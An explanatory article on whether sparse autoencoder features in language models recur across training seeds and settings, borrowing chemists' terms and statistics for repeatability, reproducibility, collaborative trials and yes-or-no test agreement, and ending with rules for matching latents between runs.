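# Reproducibility of sparse autoencoder features across seeds and training choices

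## Sparse autoencoders, features and the problem of repeat runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can name, called features. One SAE can yield thousands or even millions of features. SAEs have become a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. But training an SAE a second time on the same signals, changing only the random numbers it starts from, produces a partly different set of features. Chemists also expect slightly different results when a laboratory measures one sample twice, and they have agreed on terms for how much the results differ and under what conditions.

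### Why neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a vector (a list of numbers) of activations. Pythia-70M, a small open model used in many SAE experiments, has 512 numbers per token in its residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Researchers also take activations from the feedforward network, or MLP, a block inside each layer that transforms each token's vector separately.

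Such a vector is hard to interpret one number, or neuron, at a time. Collecting the texts that make a neuron's value large and looking for what they have in common works occasionally. But most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs with no apparent connection to each other, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model that gives each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions can store more features, but with some interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of its neighbours. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features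 in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that the extra capacity outweighs the interference only when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, so overlapping features are seldom active together. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction that involves many neurons, so it can't be found by inspecting neurons one at a time.

Much of the early evidence came from toy networks, where researchers at Anthropic knew the true features because they had put them into the data. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the development of SAEs back to that work. For a full-sized language model, nobody has a list of true features to check against.

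### How an SAE works

Write $x$ for one activation vector with $d$ numbers. An SAE with $n$ latents turns it into $n$ activation values $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from those values. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with $\sigma$ standing for whichever activation function the designer picks:

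$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the vector and takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. A row that points the same way as the vector gets a high score. The encoder then adds a bias to each latent's score, and the activation function sets most of the scores to zero.

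The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in activation space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each latent in an SAE has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder column, which it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Together, the decoder columns form the dictionary. For example, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional vectors. At their sparsest setting, the SAE reconstructs each vector as a sum of 64 of the 8,192 directions.

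Training pushes on two things at once. The classic loss, for an SAE whose activation function is a ReLU (which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activation values, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors sparsity. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder vector at one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. Fixing the lengths also makes runs easier to compare, because two decoder vectors can then differ only in direction, and their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones)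 equals their dot product.

The L1 penalty has a known flaw. It drags all positive activations toward zero, including those that the reconstruction needs. Most of the newer variants drop it and control sparsity through the activation function:

- **TopK** keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each vector and zeroes the rest. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the designer picks the number of active latents directly.
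- **BatchTopK** spreads the same budget over a batch. As the appendix to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, it pools the scores from all $B$ vectors in the batch and keeps the $kB$ largest, so one token may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling.
- **JumpReLU** passes a latent's score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Training normally learns a separate threshold for each latent.

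Whether a latent fires depends on the scores of all the latents under TopK, but only on its own score under JumpReLU. For this reason, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaced TopK with JumpReLU after training, using one shared threshold that left $k$ latents active per token on average.

Researchers judge a trained SAE by how well it reconstructs activations. A common measure is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always predicting the average activation. Researchers also count dead latents, which have stopped activating. Gao and colleagues treated a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

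These numbers don't show that individual latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent at a time. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading its decoder vectors densely through the space, yet have no interesting structure. Training optimizes for sparse reconstruction, and many different dictionaries may achieve it about equally well. The dictionary a run learns depends partly on the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights.

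### Latents, features and verbal explanations

The literature uses the word "feature" inconsistently. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large collection of SAEs for one of Meta's open models, applies it to the SAEs' hidden units. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, make a more useful distinction. A latent is a unit of one particular SAE, and a feature is the concept or pattern that the latent stands for. Comparing repeat runs depends on this distinction, because two SAEs never share a latent, but their latents can stand for the same feature.

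Even a latent that seems easy to interpret can be hard to label precisely. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing its direction from the model's activations hurt prediction of the letter "s" the most, as expected if the model uses it for possessives and words like "let's". But the same dictionary had other apostrophe latents, one for contexts like "I'll" and another for contexts like "don't", so "the apostrophe feature" is an imprecise label.

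Researchers use a language model to name latents because there are thousands of them, too many to name by hand. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from earlier work at OpenAI. They collect passages on which the latent fires, and a language model reads them and writes a short description. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on each of several new passages. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while the equally fluent "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so a fluent description can fail to predict how strongly a latent fires.

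Paulo and Belrose used two simpler tests. In detection, the language model gets the explanation, 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it does not, and sorts the passages into the two groups. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing would score about 0.5. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the model judges whether the latent fires on them. For their SAEs with 32K latents, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62.

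These scores can overstate how well an explanation fits a latent. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Under the older scoring method, an explanation that covered every instance of "stop" scored well because it caught all the true cases and the method barely penalised false ones. A worse problem for studying repeat runs is that each score measures only how well a description fits one latent in one SAE, not whether another training run would produce that latent. Relying on explanations alone is also risky. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, still produce latents with plausible automatic explanations.

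### What a second run does to a claim

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131K latents each on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. They used the same data and changed only the seed. By the matching rule they chose, the two SAEs shared about 30% of their features. In late 2026, Lim and colleagues still cited that figure to show why stability needs study.

In one of two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on a smaller model, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a very good detection score of 0.865. The best match that the matching procedure found in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10, and its explanation was about characters embedded in longer words, often in other languages. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it doesn't show how different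 unmatched latents typically are. But somebody who had trained only the first SAE could reasonably have reported that the model has a feature for countries in Supreme Court citations, even though the second SAE had no such latent.

Papers often make statements of this form, which combine two claims. The first is that the SAE's dictionary contains a latent that fires on X. The second is that X is one of the units in which the language model represents things. A single run can establish the first claim but not the second, because it cannot show whether the latent comes from the model or from the SAE's starting weights. Lim and colleagues likewise argue that if a feature is stable across seeds, its properties carry over beyond one training run, so researchers can use it to learn about the model.

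Variation between seeds also weakens claims that a feature is absent, perhaps more than claims that one is present. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that SAEs might one day list every feature in a model, which might let auditors check that the model will never lie. An auditor who searches one dictionary for a feature related to lying and finds none has learned little if a second seed would have found many features that the first missed. Paulo and Belrose found that latents without a counterpart are often quite interpretable, so they shouldn't be dismissed as noise. They conclude that an SAE provides a pragmatically useful way of dividing activation space, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

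Some findings don't depend on a feature recurring across runs, though. When Cunningham and colleagues deleted the apostrophe direction, the prediction of "s" dropped, which is a fact about the language model even if no other SAE learns that exact direction. The experiment leaves open whether the direction is a natural unit of the model or one of many that would have produced a similar effect.

### Words for repeat measurements

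Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for this situation. They appear in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012 edition) and in ISO 5725-1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023).

Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree with each other under stated conditions. Trueness is how close the average of many measurements comes to the true or accepted value, and an older word for poor trueness is bias. The ISO standard uses "accuracy" to cover both precision and trueness. Suppose a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and a laboratory reads 12.1, 12.0 and 12.1. These readings have excellent precision but poor trueness, and more repeats on the same faulty instrument won't reveal the fault.

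Agreement between SAE runs is therefore evidence only of precision. Measuring trueness requires a reference value, and real language models don't have one. Researchers can measure trueness directly only when they have planted the features themselves, as in the toy networks.

Precision also depends on what the experimenter allows to vary, so metrologists have separate terms for precision under different conditions. The right-hand column below applies these terms to SAEs.

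| Term | In a laboratory | With SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same procedure, people, instrument, operating conditions and place, within a short time | Same activations, code and settings; only the seed changes |
| Intermediate precision | Same procedure and place over a longer time; people, calibrations or instruments may change | One team changes the data, dictionary size, sparsity or architecture |
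| Reproducibility (interlaboratory) | Different places, people and instruments, possibly different procedures | Different teams, each with its own code and settings |

ISO describes repeatability as the extreme with the least variation in results and reproducibility as the extreme with the most. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B is a repeatability result, so on ISO's account one would expect agreement between separate teams to be even lower.

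These terms do not transfer perfectly to SAEs. Intermediate precision assumes an unchanged measurement procedure, and switching from TopK to JumpReLU arguably changes the procedure. The vocabulary's remedy, listing which conditions changed and which did not, is sound. ISO 5725 also covers only methods that return a single value on a continuous scale, such as a concentration, whereas an SAE returns thousands of vectors, and the question is whether each one reappears in another run. The vocabulary that clinical laboratories use for properties without a numerical size is a closer fit. In it, IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines intermediate precision conditions in almost the same words, but for "examinations" instead of measurements.

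In computer science, "reproducibility" commonly means that someone reruns the original code on the original data and gets the original numbers, while "replicability" means that a new study with its own code or data reaches the same finding. Some groups have used the two words the other way round. An SAE can be perfectly reproducible in the rerun-the-code sense, since a fixed seed should produce the same dictionary, but its features may still be missing from a dictionary trained with a different seed. The metrological sense of reproducibility is therefore the relevant one for judging whether a feature is a finding.

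In all of these comparisons, the language model's weights are frozen and only the SAE is retrained. Whether different language models develop the same features is a separate question. Lim and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues, who found similar SAE feature spaces across models, especially in the middle layers, and by Son and colleagues, who reported shared representations across models of different sizes. When SAEs trained on two language models are compared latent by latent, some mismatches come from differences between the models and others from variation between SAE training runs. If two SAEs trained on the same Llama model share 30% of their features, then a 30% overlap between SAEs trained on two different models may not reflect any difference between the models.

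## How analytical chemists measure the precision of a method

Analytical chemists measure a method's precision by running a collaborative trial, in which several laboratories analyse portions of the same material by the same written procedure. CIPAC, an international council that tests methods for analysing pesticides, stresses that such a trial primarily tests the method, not the laboratory. A proficiency test evaluates the laboratories instead. They usually choose their own methods, and the organiser checks whether each gets an acceptable answer. With SAEs, a collaborative trial would test a training recipe rather than any one dictionary or team.

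### Running a collaborative trial

The usual design comes from part 2 of the ISO 5725 series. A panel of people who know the method plans the trial and sends samples of several materials to several laboratories. Every laboratory measures every material the same number of times. If eight laboratories each measure five materials twice, the panel gets 80 results.

The organiser must send every laboratory the same material, because a difference between samples would look like a difference between laboratories. ISO warns that a mixture of powders with different densities can separate if shaken in transport, and that samples which react with air may need sealed ampoules. This is easier for SAE researchers, who can copy a file of stored activations exactly.

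Precision usually changes with concentration, so testing one material is rarely enough. AOAC, an association that validates analytical methods, recommends at least five, according to *Guidelines for Collaborative Study Procedures* from USP, which publishes the United States' official drug standards. Three are enough only when the method is used for a single specification level in a single kind of sample.

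Within a laboratory, one operator measures a material repeatedly on the same equipment, within a short time and without recalibrating between measurements. The measurements must also be independent, as if each portion were a different material. This is difficult when the operator knows that the second portion is the same as the first and remembers the first reading. ISO therefore suggests that organisers consider coding the samples so that the operator can't tell which ones are repeats. But the operator must then measure all the coded samples within a short time, or they no longer count as repeats under the same conditions.

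ISO defines a "laboratory" in this design as a combination of operator, equipment and test site, so one site can supply several laboratories if it has several operators with independent sets of equipment. By that definition, two people at one company who each wrote their own SAE training code and ran it on their own hardware might count as two laboratories.

The trial also needs enough laboratories, because a standard deviation estimated from only a few is imprecise. *Harmonised guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis*, from the intergovernmental wine organisation OIV, notes that the internationally accepted protocols set a minimum number. If laboratory averages are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from $p$ of them has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2(p-1)}$, which is 35% for five laboratories and 16% for twenty. Taking more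 measurements in each of five laboratories hardly helps, because the trial still has only five examples of how laboratories differ.

A statistician checks the results for outliers before calculating the method's precision. Cochran's test identifies a laboratory whose repeat measurements vary much more than the others', and Grubbs' tests identify a laboratory whose average is far from the others'. The final figures cover only the remaining laboratories, so excluding one can change how precise the method appears.

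Chabirand, Loiseau and colleagues (2017), in *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, report a trial of tests for flavescence dorée, a grapevine disease, that shows how hard that decision can be. Fourteen laboratories in ten European countries took part in the first stage. One had skipped a step of its method, and excluding it is easy to defend because it wasn't running the method on trial. Another got a positive result on all nine of the negative samples. The organisers excluded that one too, suspecting contamination, though they found no clear technical explanation. But a method that goes badly wrong in one competent laboratory may also go wrong in others, and excluding the laboratory leaves that risk out of the published figures. A researcher who drops a poorly trained SAE from a comparison of seeds faces the same problem, and should fix the grounds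 for exclusion before looking at the agreement.

### Separating laboratory effects from random error

ISO models each result as a sum of three parts:

$$y = m + B + e$$

Here $m$ is the general average for the material, and $B$ is the laboratory effect, the amount by which one laboratory's average differs from $m$. $B$ is the same for every result from that laboratory. It might arise, for example, because the laboratory's balance reads slightly high. The random error $e$ varies from one result to the next.

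If $B$ and $e$ are independent, their variances add:

$$s_R^2 = s_L^2 + s_r^2$$

The repeatability variance $s_r^2$ measures the scatter of $e$ within a laboratory, averaged over the laboratories. The between-laboratory variance $s_L^2$ measures the scatter of $B$. Their sum is the reproducibility variance $s_R^2$, which measures the scatter of single results from different laboratories.

The statistician estimates the two parts by analysis of variance. The first step is to calculate how much the repeats scatter around their own laboratory's average, which gives the within-laboratory mean square and estimates $s_r^2$ directly. The second is to calculate how much the laboratory averages scatter around the overall average and multiply by $n$, the number of repeats per laboratory. This between-laboratory mean square has an expected value of $n s_L^2 + s_r^2$. It includes $s_r^2$ because the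 averages would differ a little even if the laboratories were identical, since each average contains some random error. Subtracting that contribution gives

$$s_L^2 = \frac{\text{MS}_{\text{between}} - \text{MS}_{\text{within}}}{n}$$

Suppose laboratories each measure a contaminant twice, in milligrams per kilogram, and the mean squares are 4 within laboratories and 22 between them. Then the repeatability variance $s_r^2$ is 4, and the between-laboratory variance $s_L^2$ is $(22 - 4)/2 = 9$. The corresponding standard deviations are 2 and 3 mg/kg, and the reproducibility standard deviation $s_R$ is $\sqrt{4 + 9}$, or about 3.6 mg/kg.

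Chemists often convert these into limits on the difference between two results. The difference between two independent results with standard deviation $s$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and a normally distributed quantity stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its average 95% of the time. Multiplying 1.96 by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 2.77, which people usually round to 2.8:

$$r \approx 2.8\,s_r \qquad R \approx 2.8\,s_R$$

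In the example, the repeatability limit $r$ is about 5.5 and the reproducibility limit $R$ is about 10. A difference of 7 between two measurements of the same sample is normal for this method if they come from different laboratories, but if one laboratory made both, something has probably gone wrong.

Repeating a measurement many times in one laboratory reduces the random error but not the laboratory effect. In the example, the average of 100 repeats from one laboratory would still have a standard deviation of about 3 around the general average. Similarly, a team that trains its SAE with a hundred seeds learns a lot about the effect of the seed but nothing about the effect of its own code and settings.

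In chemistry, the laboratory's contribution is usually large. *The ‘Horwitz ratio’* (2015), a study of food-analysis trials reported between 1990 and 2000, found that the median ratio of $s_R$ to $s_r$ was close to 2, though the ratio varied widely and was sometimes much higher. At a ratio of 2, the laboratory effect accounts for three quarters of the reproducibility variance, so a single laboratory repeating its own work would observe only the remaining quarter. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for SAEs, but the chemists' experience is good grounds for not taking agreement between seeds as a guide to agreement between teams.

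### How much disagreement chemists accept

Chemists often judge whether the standard deviations from a trial are small enough by comparing them with those from other trials. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee (AMC), William Horwitz found from a great many collaborative trials that the relative standard deviation between laboratories doubled each time the concentration fell by a factor of 100. It was about 2% for a pure substance, 4% at a concentration of 1% and 8% at 0.01%.

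IUPAC's *Horwitz equation* expresses the pattern as

$$s_{R,H} = 0.02\,w^{0.8495}$$

where $w$ is the mass fraction, meaning the substance's share of the sample's mass. Dividing by $w$ gives the relative standard deviation, $0.02\,w^{-0.1505}$. At 1 part per million, $w$ is $10^{-6}$ and the relative standard deviation comes to about 16%.

To judge a method, chemists divide the reproducibility standard deviation from its trial by the Horwitz value to get the Horwitz ratio, or HorRat. A method with a relative standard deviation of 24% at 1 part per million would have a HorRat of 1.5. IUPAC's *Horwitz ratio* treats values between 0.5 and 2.0 as acceptable in practice. CIPAC fully accepts only values between 0.3 and 1. It accepts values up to 2 if there is a reasonable explanation, and nothing above 2.

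CIPAC also asks for an explanation of values below 0.3, because agreement that close may mean that the trial had too few participants or that the laboratories knew the answer in advance. Similarly, if two teams' dictionaries agree far better than one team's repeat runs usually do, SAE researchers could check whether the teams shared code or starting weights.

The Horwitz curve is empirical. It describes the precision that laboratories have achieved, which may be better or worse than the user of a result needs. It also seems to depend little on instruments, since AMC reports that trials from the 1920s fall on the same curve as later ones despite major advances in technology. *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations* (Thompson, 2000) found that trials below 100 parts per billion gave systematically smaller standard deviations than the curve predicts, and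 that a constant relative standard deviation fitted better. The Horwitz equation gives a relative standard deviation of about 45% at 1 part per billion, so a method could pass the HorRat test there and still be less precise than its competitors.

Laboratories that measure drugs in blood and other biological samples work to fixed limits instead. ICH, the international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, sets them in its guideline M10. To validate a method based on chromatography, a laboratory prepares quality control samples by adding known amounts of the drug to the kind of sample it will later analyse. It prepares at least four concentrations and measures each at least five times per run, in at least three runs spread over two or more days. The results must meet two limits at each concentration:

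- The measured concentration must be within 15% of the amount added.
- The relative standard deviation must be no more than 15%.

Both limits rise to 20% at the lowest concentration the method is meant to quantify. The laboratory must report all its results, including those outside the limits, except those with an obvious and documented error.

The first limit concerns trueness and the second precision. Both are regulatory conventions about how much error is tolerable, and they are the same for every drug, whereas the Horwitz curve predicts what laboratories will achieve. The limits aren't especially tight. With a relative standard deviation of 15%, two results on the same sample can differ by about 42% of their average before the difference becomes unusual. The 15% isn't comparable with Horwitz's 16% at 1 part per million, because the ICH figure covers runs within one laboratory and the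 Horwitz figure covers different laboratories.

SAE researchers can't use either kind of limit directly, because the Horwitz approach requires many past trials and the ICH trueness limit requires samples of known content. They can still base an acceptance limit on past performance or on the needs of the user, and they should state which they chose.

### Methods that answer yes or no

Microbiologists who test food for *Listeria* often want to know only whether the bacterium is present. A yes-or-no result like this is closer to the SAE case than a measured concentration is, because a new training run either finds a given feature again or doesn't. Langton, Chevennement and colleagues (2002), in *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods*, considered the usual measures of repeatability and reproducibility inapplicable to such tests and proposed two replacements. Accordance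 is the probability that two tests of identical material in the same laboratory give the same result, and concordance is the equivalent probability for tests in different laboratories.

Suppose that five laboratories each test ten portions of a contaminated food. Four of them detect the bacterium in all ten portions, and the fifth detects it in five. For a laboratory with $x$ positive results out of $n$, accordance is the share of all possible pairs of results that agree:

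$$A_i = \frac{x(x-1) + (n-x)(n-x-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This is 1 for each of the first four laboratories and $(5 \times 4 + 5 \times 4)/90$, or 0.44, for the fifth. The average over the five is 0.89.

Concordance is calculated from pairs of laboratories, and the five laboratories form ten pairs. Six pairs include only laboratories that always detect the bacterium, so their results always agree. The other four pairs include the fifth laboratory, and their results agree half the time. Concordance is therefore $(6 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5)/10$, or 0.80. ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) gives a longer formula, based on the total number of positive results, that leads to the same value.

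These measures are closely related to the variances in the earlier model. If a positive result counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, the squared difference between two results is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. The average squared difference between two independent results is also twice their variance. It follows that

$$1 - A = 2 s_r^2 \qquad 1 - C = 2 s_R^2$$

where $A$ is accordance and $C$ is concordance. In the example, $s_r^2$ is about 0.056, $s_R^2$ is 0.10, and the difference of 0.044 is the between-laboratory variance. So the idea of splitting variation into a part within laboratories and a part between them survives the move to yes/no answers.

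What changes is how to read the numbers. If every laboratory detects the bacterium with probability $p$, two independent results agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 0.905 whether $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05, so a test that almost never finds the bacterium gives matching results as often as one that almost always finds it. Similarly, if only one SAE in twenty learned some feature, about 90% of pairs of SAEs would agree on it, nearly always because both lacked it. High agreement on a feature therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what fraction of runs learned it.

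The second stage of the grapevine trial contains a striking example. Five laboratories tested 15 samples five times each, and every sample contained the organism that causes the disease, at various dilutions. These are Chabirand and colleagues' overall results for three of the methods:

| Method | Samples detected | Accordance | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 73.9% | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| M2 | 32.3% | 92.5% | 52.1% |
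| M5 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 93.0% |

Someone who looked only at repeatability would prefer M2 to M1, even though M2 missed two thirds of the positives. On one sample, M2 had an accordance of 1.00 and a concordance of 0.40. With five laboratories, those values are possible only if each laboratory got the same answer all five times and three laboratories disagreed with the other two. More repeats within any one laboratory would not have revealed that disagreement.

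Chabirand and colleagues calculated accordance by applying $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ to each laboratory's observed detection rate. This formula effectively pairs each result with itself as well as with the others, which inflates agreement when there are few repeats. In the example with ten portions, the effect is small: 0.90 instead of 0.89. But if a researcher trains two SAEs and only one has the feature, the formula gives an agreement of 0.5, even though the only pair of runs disagrees.

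To compare accordance with concordance, Langton and colleagues introduced the concordance odds ratio:

$$\text{COR} = \frac{A(1-C)}{C(1-A)}$$

The odds ratio equals 1 when results from different laboratories agree as often as results from the same laboratory, and in the five-laboratory example it is 2. ISO cautions against measuring the laboratory effect by the plain difference between accordance and concordance, because both depend strongly on the detection rate. But the odds ratio becomes infinite when accordance is exactly 1 and concordance is lower, as happened for M2 on that sample. This can easily happen with only a few repeats.

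ISO applies two tests for whether a laboratory effect is real or due to chance, and they can disagree on the same data. The first compares the laboratories' counts of positive results, and the second compares accordance with concordance, entering each as a number of agreeing pairs out of 100. In a *Listeria* trial with ten laboratories and five repeats, eight laboratories detected the bacterium every time and two detected it three times out of five. The laboratory effect was significant by the first test (p = 0.04) but not by the second (p = 0.34). In a trial of a skin-allergy test with five laboratories and three repeats, the effect was significant by ISO's second test (p = 0.01) but not by its first (p = 0.14).

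The test on counts is easier to trust. The skin-allergy trial had only 15 results in total, so treating each agreement rate as if it came from 100 separate pairs overstates the evidence. It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing SAEs, because two dictionaries may each contain thousands of latents but provide only two results for any single feature.

For yes/no methods, AOAC plots the probability of detection (POD) against concentration. POD is the fraction of tests at a given concentration that are positive. In the grapevine trial, the POD for M5 fell from 100% at the strongest dilution to 87% at the weakest, while M2 fell from 43% to 20%. Unlike accordance, the curve shows how often a method detects its target, and it lets chemists compare two methods at the same concentration. Chabirand and colleagues also split the variance of the yes/no results into within-laboratory and between-laboratory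 parts, as in the ISO model. An SAE version would plot the chance that a new run finds a feature against some property of the feature, such as how often it occurs in the training text.

A yes/no result often comes from applying a cut-off to a continuous reading. In the first stage of the grapevine trial, one laboratory apparently could not determine the cut-off for M5 and reported six of its nine negative samples as indeterminate. SAE researchers face the same issue when they use cosine similarity to decide whether two features match, and the agreement they report depends on the cut-off they choose.

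### Applying the scheme to SAE training

Accordance and concordance apply to SAEs if we treat a team as a laboratory and a seed as a portion. In the worked example, each of four teams would find a feature with all ten of its seeds, and a fifth team would find it with only five. The table lists what researchers would report at each level of precision.

| Level | What varies | What to report for one feature |
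|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Only the seed | Detection rate and accordance |
| Intermediate precision | Data, dictionary size, sparsity or architecture, within one team | Detection rate under each setting, and agreement between settings |
| Reproducibility (interlaboratory) | The team and its code, with one shared recipe or each team's own | Detection rate for each team, and concordance |

The last row covers two different experiments. In a collaborative trial, all the teams would follow one written recipe, so any disagreement would come from how they carried it out. Teams that chose their own recipes would probably agree less, and their disagreements would be harder to interpret. Medical laboratories have this difficulty too. *Interlaboratory comparison of immunoprecipitation-based testing for myositis-specific autoantibodies* compared four laboratories that tested blood samples for antibodies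 linked to a muscle disease, each with its own workflow. All four laboratories agreed on the antibody in only two of the six samples that at least one of them called positive. In a third sample, three laboratories reported the same antibody and the fourth did not, because its workflow didn't cover it. Likewise, an SAE may lack a feature because its dictionary is too small to include it, rather than because training missed it by chance.

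No team appears to have organised either kind of multi-team trial for SAEs. The published comparisons belong in the first two rows. ISO intends its basic method for standardised procedures in regular use in several laboratories, but allows it for a preliminary estimate on newer ones. A first SAE trial would give only a preliminary estimate, since teams still disagree about the procedure itself.

The comparison with chemistry is weakest on trueness. A laboratory can check its method on a reference material of known content, such as blood with a measured amount of a drug added. Real language models have no reference value, so several SAE teams could agree perfectly and all be wrong.

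## Deciding when two runs have found the same feature

A researcher who retrains an SAE gets thousands of new latents and must first decide which of them, if any, is the same feature that the earlier run found.

Latents can't be matched across runs by their index. If two latents in a trained SAE, say 5 and 900, swap places, each keeping its encoder row, bias and decoder column, the reconstruction is the same sum in a different order and the SAE behaves exactly as before. An SAE with $n$ latents has $n!$ equivalent orderings, and training doesn't favor any of them. Two runs that learned identical features would almost certainly store them in different positions, so comparing latent 5 in one run with latent 5 in the other would show hardly any agreement.

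The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary. In a ReLU SAE, the length of a decoder vector would be arbitrary too, because a longer vector can be offset by a smaller activation, as Paulo and Belrose point out, but researchers usually fix the length. To handle the arbitrary order, they need a matching rule, which pairs latents by their properties instead of their positions. Most published rules compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity.

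### Pairing latents by direction

The simplest rule is nearest neighbour. A latent in SAE A has a match if the largest cosine similarity between its decoder vector and any decoder vector in SAE B is at least a threshold $\theta$, usually 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues use this rule to estimate each feature's reappearance probability. They train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in seed, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the other $N$ contain a match for each of the anchor's latents:

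$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge \theta\Big\}$$

$d_i^{(0)}$ is the anchor's $i$-th decoder vector, $d_j^{(k)}$ is the $j$-th decoder vector of SAE $k$, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 when true and 0 otherwise. $\hat{p}_i$ is the detection rate from the food trials, calculated separately for every latent in one dictionary. In their main experiment, $N$ is 95. They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

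Nearest neighbour lets several latents in A share one partner in B. One-to-one assignment forbids that. It looks for the permutation $\pi$, a way of giving each latent in A its own partner in B, that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B\big)$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best permutation without trying all $n!$ of them. It assigns every latent a partner, even when the match is poor, so the researcher still needs a threshold to separate real matches from poor ones.

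The two rules can disagree. Suppose each SAE has only two latents, with these cosine similarities:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Under nearest-neighbour matching, $a_1$ and $a_2$ both match $b_1$, so SAE A's shared fraction is 100%. SAE B's is 50%, because $b_1$ matches $a_1$ but $b_2$ has no neighbour above 0.30. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total of 1.00, while pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 1.10. The algorithm therefore chooses the second pairing, even though $a_1$ and $b_1$ are the closest pair in the table. At a threshold of 0.7, only $a_2$ and $b_1$ then count as shared.

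Paulo and Belrose compare encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors, because two latents can write nearly the same direction into the reconstruction but fire on different inputs. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on each set of vectors, and count two latents as a shared feature only if both assignments pair them and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The decoder starts training as a copy of the encoder, but the two can drift apart, so the assignments can differ. On two SAEs with 32K latents, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose two assignments agreed and 0.33 for those whose assignments disagreed.

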